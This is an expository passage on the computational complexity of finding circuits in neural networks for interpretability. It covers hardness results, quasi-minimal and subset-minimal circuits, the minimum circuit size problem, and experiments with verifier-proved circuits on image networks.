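No computer could test every subset of a large network's components, but a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to link 20 towns with 19 roads, yet a simple procedure finds the cheapest way by repeatedly building the cheapest road between two towns that aren't yet connected, even indirectly. Complexity theory studies which searches have shortcuts like this. Whether the search for a circuit has one depends on what a researcher wants the circuit to do.

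### Hard problems

Suppose one algorithm takes n² steps on a network of n units and another takes 2ⁿ. The last column assumes a billion steps a second.

| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe that none exists.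 The hardness results below rest on that belief or similar ones.

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the exponential growth depends only on some quantity k that stays small in practice. An algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps, for instance, needs about a billion steps when n is a million and k is 10. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Problems that are W[1]-hard almost certainly have no such algorithm.

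One can also settle for an approximate answer, such as a circuit at most 10% larger than the smallest. Some NP-hard problems, but not all, have fast algorithms that get as close to the best answer as one likes, though closer answers take more computing time.

### The smallest sufficient circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in a multilayer perceptron, treating each neuron as a unit. Their basic problem is to take a network, an input x and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on x as the whole network, or report that there isn't one. Neurons outside the circuit contribute zero.

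This is the local version, in which the circuit has to work only on known inputs, whereas a global circuit has to work on every possible input. In the handmade XOR network, h1 alone is a local circuit for the input (1, 0), but a global circuit needs both hidden units.

The local version is NP-complete, so finding a small circuit may take very long, but anyone can check a proposed one by running it. The global version is probably harder. It is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class above NP, because even checking a proposed circuit can mean trying every input.

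Programs called SAT solvers handle many large NP-complete problems well, and the local version can be translated quickly into a form they accept. No such fast translation exists for the global version, unless theorists are wrong about how the two versions' complexity classes relate. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

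They analysed several other questions in the same way. The next table includes the class coNP, the counterpart of NP for problems where a counterexample can be checked quickly.

| What a researcher wants to find | For known inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the same output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
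| A small set that, when patched, carries one input's output over to others | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a chosen set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Neurons that are active on one list of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time | Open |

The last question is easy for known inputs because a researcher can look at each neuron separately. All the others involve combinations.

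The basic problem stays W[1]-hard even if the depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight, the largest bias and the size of the circuit are all small at once. The obvious way to find a small circuit is to try every set of neurons of that size, but 10,000 neurons contain about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the whole network is small, but in that case one can already try every set.

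Approximation doesn't help much either. For the first four rows of the table, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. These results alone don't rule out a method that always finds a set at most twice the smallest size. But for some of the problems, such as finding a set that overlaps every sufficient circuit, the proofs rule out a guarantee of any fixed multiple.

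Even counting the sufficient circuits is intractable, so no clever algorithm is likely to extend the exhaustive counts for tiny networks to large ones.

### A puzzle built into a network

Proofs of this kind work by reduction. They show that a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve an old one that theorists already know to be hard. Here the old problem is to find k people in a group who all know each other, called a clique. Given a group, we can build this network:

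- one input neuron, set to 1
- a neuron for each person, which is active when the input neuron is
- a neuron for each pair who know each other, which is active only when both people's neurons are
- an output neuron, which gives 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active

The number k(k − 1)/2 is how many pairs there are among k people, so it is 3 when k is 3.

Suppose A, B and C all know each other, C knows D, and D knows E. The network has 12 neurons, and its output is 1 because all five pair neurons are active. A circuit needs only three of these pair neurons. If it uses the pairs among A, B and C, it has eight neurons: one for the input, three for people, three for pairs and one for the output.

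If A knows D instead of C, no three people all know each other, so any three pairs involve at least four people and the smallest circuit has nine neurons. The network therefore has a circuit of eight neurons exactly when the group contains a clique of three.

The puzzle is easy when k is 3, because we can try every trio, but it becomes hard when k grows with the size of the group. The network always has four layers, one input and one output, and all its connections have weight 1, so limiting the depth or the size of the weights doesn't make the search easier.

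### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues also describe a more modest goal that is easy to reach, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron, called the breaking point, whose removal destroys the behaviour. The rest of the circuit may include neurons that do nothing useful.

If we remove a network's neurons one at a time, in any order, its behaviour must break at some step, because the whole network reproduces the behaviour and a network with no neurons doesn't. We can find such a step by repeatedly testing the circuit halfway between one that works and one that fails.

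Suppose a network has eight units, and its behaviour on some input needs unit 3 or unit 6, either of which is enough. A researcher who doesn't know this removes the units in order from 1 to 8.

| Test | Units removed | Units left | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | none | 1 to 8 | intact |
| Known at the start | 1 to 8 | none | broken |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | intact |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | 7 and 8 | broken |
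| 3 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 8 | intact |

After three tests, the researcher has a circuit of units 6, 7 and 8, with unit 6 as the breaking point. The number of tests grows much more slowly than the number of units, and a million units would need about 20 tests.

The result doesn't show that units 7 and 8 are useless, or that a circuit of one unit exists. It also depends on the order of removal. If we start from unit 8 and work down, the same procedure returns units 1, 2 and 3, with unit 3 as the breaking point. The two circuits share no units. Neither breaking point is critical to the full network, because if we remove only unit 6, unit 3 still produces the behaviour. A researcher can improve the odds of finding a small circuit by first removing the units that seem least important, judging by gradients for example, but this doesn't guarantee one.

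The procedure is fast only for known inputs, where each test takes one or a few runs. For a circuit that has to work on all inputs, a single test may be intractable, and it is an open question whether a fast method exists.

A widely used method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems above. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it still gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why circuits often contain unneeded parts and vary with the settings. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally, and noisy scores could produce the same effects.

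### Four degrees of minimality

There are useful goals between a quasi-minimal circuit and the smallest one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four degrees. In a toy example of theirs, a network has two binary inputs, x and y, and six components:

- component 1 computes y
- components 2 and 3 both compute x
- components 4 and 5 both compute x XOR y
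- component 6 always gives 0

The network combines all six values by XOR. Equal values cancel, so its output is y. A circuit has to match the network's output on all four inputs.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any selection of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
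| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | 1 |

The circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 shows why single ablations can mislead. Removing component 2 or 3 alone breaks the circuit, so each looks essential. Removing both leaves component 1, which gives the right answer by itself.

Finding a locally minimal circuit takes up to about n² tests, because the search starts again each time it removes something. One pass of n tests is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The test isn't monotonic for the toy network, where component 1 works alone but adding component 2 breaks it.

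Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass when components are put back. The test requires the circuit to work whatever values the missing components take, within the range they can reach on a set of inputs. Putting a component back only sets it to one of the values the circuit already works with. Their proof assumes, however, that every combination of reachable values is also reachable. This is false even in the handmade XOR network, where h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 both occur but never together.

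### The smallest algorithm

The theorems so far concern where a computation takes place in a given network. Finding the smallest algorithm for a given behaviour is a separate problem, and theorists know less about it.

Its standard form is the minimum circuit size problem. The task is to decide, given the complete truth table of a Boolean function and a number s, whether some circuit of at most s logic gates computes the function. "Circuit" here means a set of gates assembled from scratch, not a subset of a network. For XOR and s = 4 the answer is yes, since "(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)" uses four gates.

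The problem is in NP, because one can check a proposed circuit against each row of the table. Nobody knows whether it is NP-complete. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) describes its status this way, and Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, still treat a proof of NP-hardness as a goal. They trace the difficulty to a result by Kabanets and Cai (2000), which implies that a proof of the usual kind would also show that some problems solvable in exponential time need very large circuits. Theorists have not proved that either.

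Another obstacle arises when s is far smaller than the truth table, the case that interests anyone who wants a short explanation. Very few truth tables have such a small circuit. According to *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025), problems with so few positive cases can't be NP-hard unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is false.

The problem is still intractable if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. Cavalar and colleagues report that the version closest to reverse engineering is NP-hard. In that version, the goal is to find the smallest circuit that fits a list of inputs and their outputs, without the full table. Anyone who studies a large network is in this position, because the full table would be too long to write out.

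Cavalar and colleagues add a result for circuits that use only AND and OR. Under a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, no polynomial-time method can reliably tell lists that fit a formula of size n from lists that don't fit any circuit of size n², or any other fixed power of n. Such a method therefore can't give even a very rough estimate of the smallest size in the worst case.

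If an algorithm can be any program, the smallest one cannot be computed in general. Its length, one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measures of simplicity, is called Kolmogorov complexity. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that this length is uncomputable because the definition puts no limit on how long the program may run. With a time limit, the shortest program can in principle be found. But a method that only recognises that a short program exists doesn't automatically supply the program, which is what a researcher needs.

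These results bear only indirectly on trained networks. The shortest program for modular addition adds two numbers and takes the remainder, but the networks researchers studied compute with points on circles. So even a perfect solver for the minimum circuit size problem could return an algorithm the network doesn't run. A researcher also has the weights, which contain information that a truth table lacks. Adolfi and colleagues consider the work on truth tables currently too general to apply to interpretability.

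### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm succeeds on every network. The clique network was built to contain a hard puzzle, and training may never produce anything similar. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. I find this evidence weak, because crude methods would return such circuits even if better methods could easily find good ones.

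They also rule out fast algorithms that give a wrong answer for only a small number of networks. This doesn't answer the objection, because the hard networks could be very numerous and still make up a negligible fraction of all networks, or of those that training produces.

The theorems also differ from practice because they require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, while researchers usually accept one that gives nearly the same probabilities or agrees on most inputs. The approximate versions of the theorems relax the requirement on the circuit's size, but not on its accuracy. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether accepting an approximate match makes the search easier.

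Redundancy in trained networks might make the search easier. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one of them. But each circuit is then a competing explanation, as units 3 and 6 were in the eight-unit example, so it is harder to choose between them.

Structure that researchers already know about can remove the difficulty. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied the related problem of finding which inputs someone can delete without changing a system's decisions. For systems in general, checking whether a single input can be deleted is coNP-complete. One example is a classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every decision on 510 test inputs, but the classifier needed 15 to preserve every decision on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs.

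Simas could establish the larger figure without trying 4.3 billion inputs because the classifier is a decision tree. Each branch covers a simple range of inputs, so comparing branches was enough. An ordinary neural network has no such list of branches, and producing one may be as hard as the original problem.

### Circuits with proofs

The practical response to hardness theorems is to try the problem and see how far one gets. Hadad and colleagues tried it with a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output for every input in a region. They give the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of the chosen images. The method starts with the full network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit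 still meets this condition.

They tested this on four image networks of the kind used in verification contests. In the network for handwritten digits (MNIST), each component was a single neuron. In the other three, each was a convolutional filter, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. For comparison, they ran the same search with tests on sampled inputs instead of proofs, then checked whether each circuit it found matched the network throughout the region.

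| Data set | Time, sampling | Time, proof | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Sampled circuits that held throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 50 min | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 10 min | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 17 min | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 3 min | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

Most of the circuits found by sampling failed on some input very close to the images on which they had passed. The circuits with proofs all held throughout these surrounding regions, by construction. They were at most about three components larger on average, but each took thousands of times longer to find.

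A second experiment addressed the choice of ablation value by requiring the verifier to prove that a circuit still worked when the missing components took any values they could reach in a region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting missing components to zero or to their averages met this standard. Finding a circuit that came with a proof took between 3 and 90 minutes, and these circuits were about the same size as the others.

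Hadad and colleagues also looked for the smallest possible circuits. Their method collects blocking sets, which are groups of components that break the behaviour when removed together. If the test is monotonic, every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. In the eight-unit example, units 3 and 6 form a blocking set, so any working circuit must include at least one of them. No working circuit can be smaller than the smallest selection that includes a member of every known blocking set.

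Making that selection is itself NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it. The search covered blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, removing components one at a time left a circuit the same size as the lower limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed the test. So people can sometimes solve a problem that is NP-hard in general, at least in small networks.

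The one-by-one search is hard to scale because it needs a separate proof attempt for every component. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, although they are improving quickly. The proofs also cover only inputs close to the chosen images. They guarantee much more than a test on samples, but far less than the global version of the problem requires.
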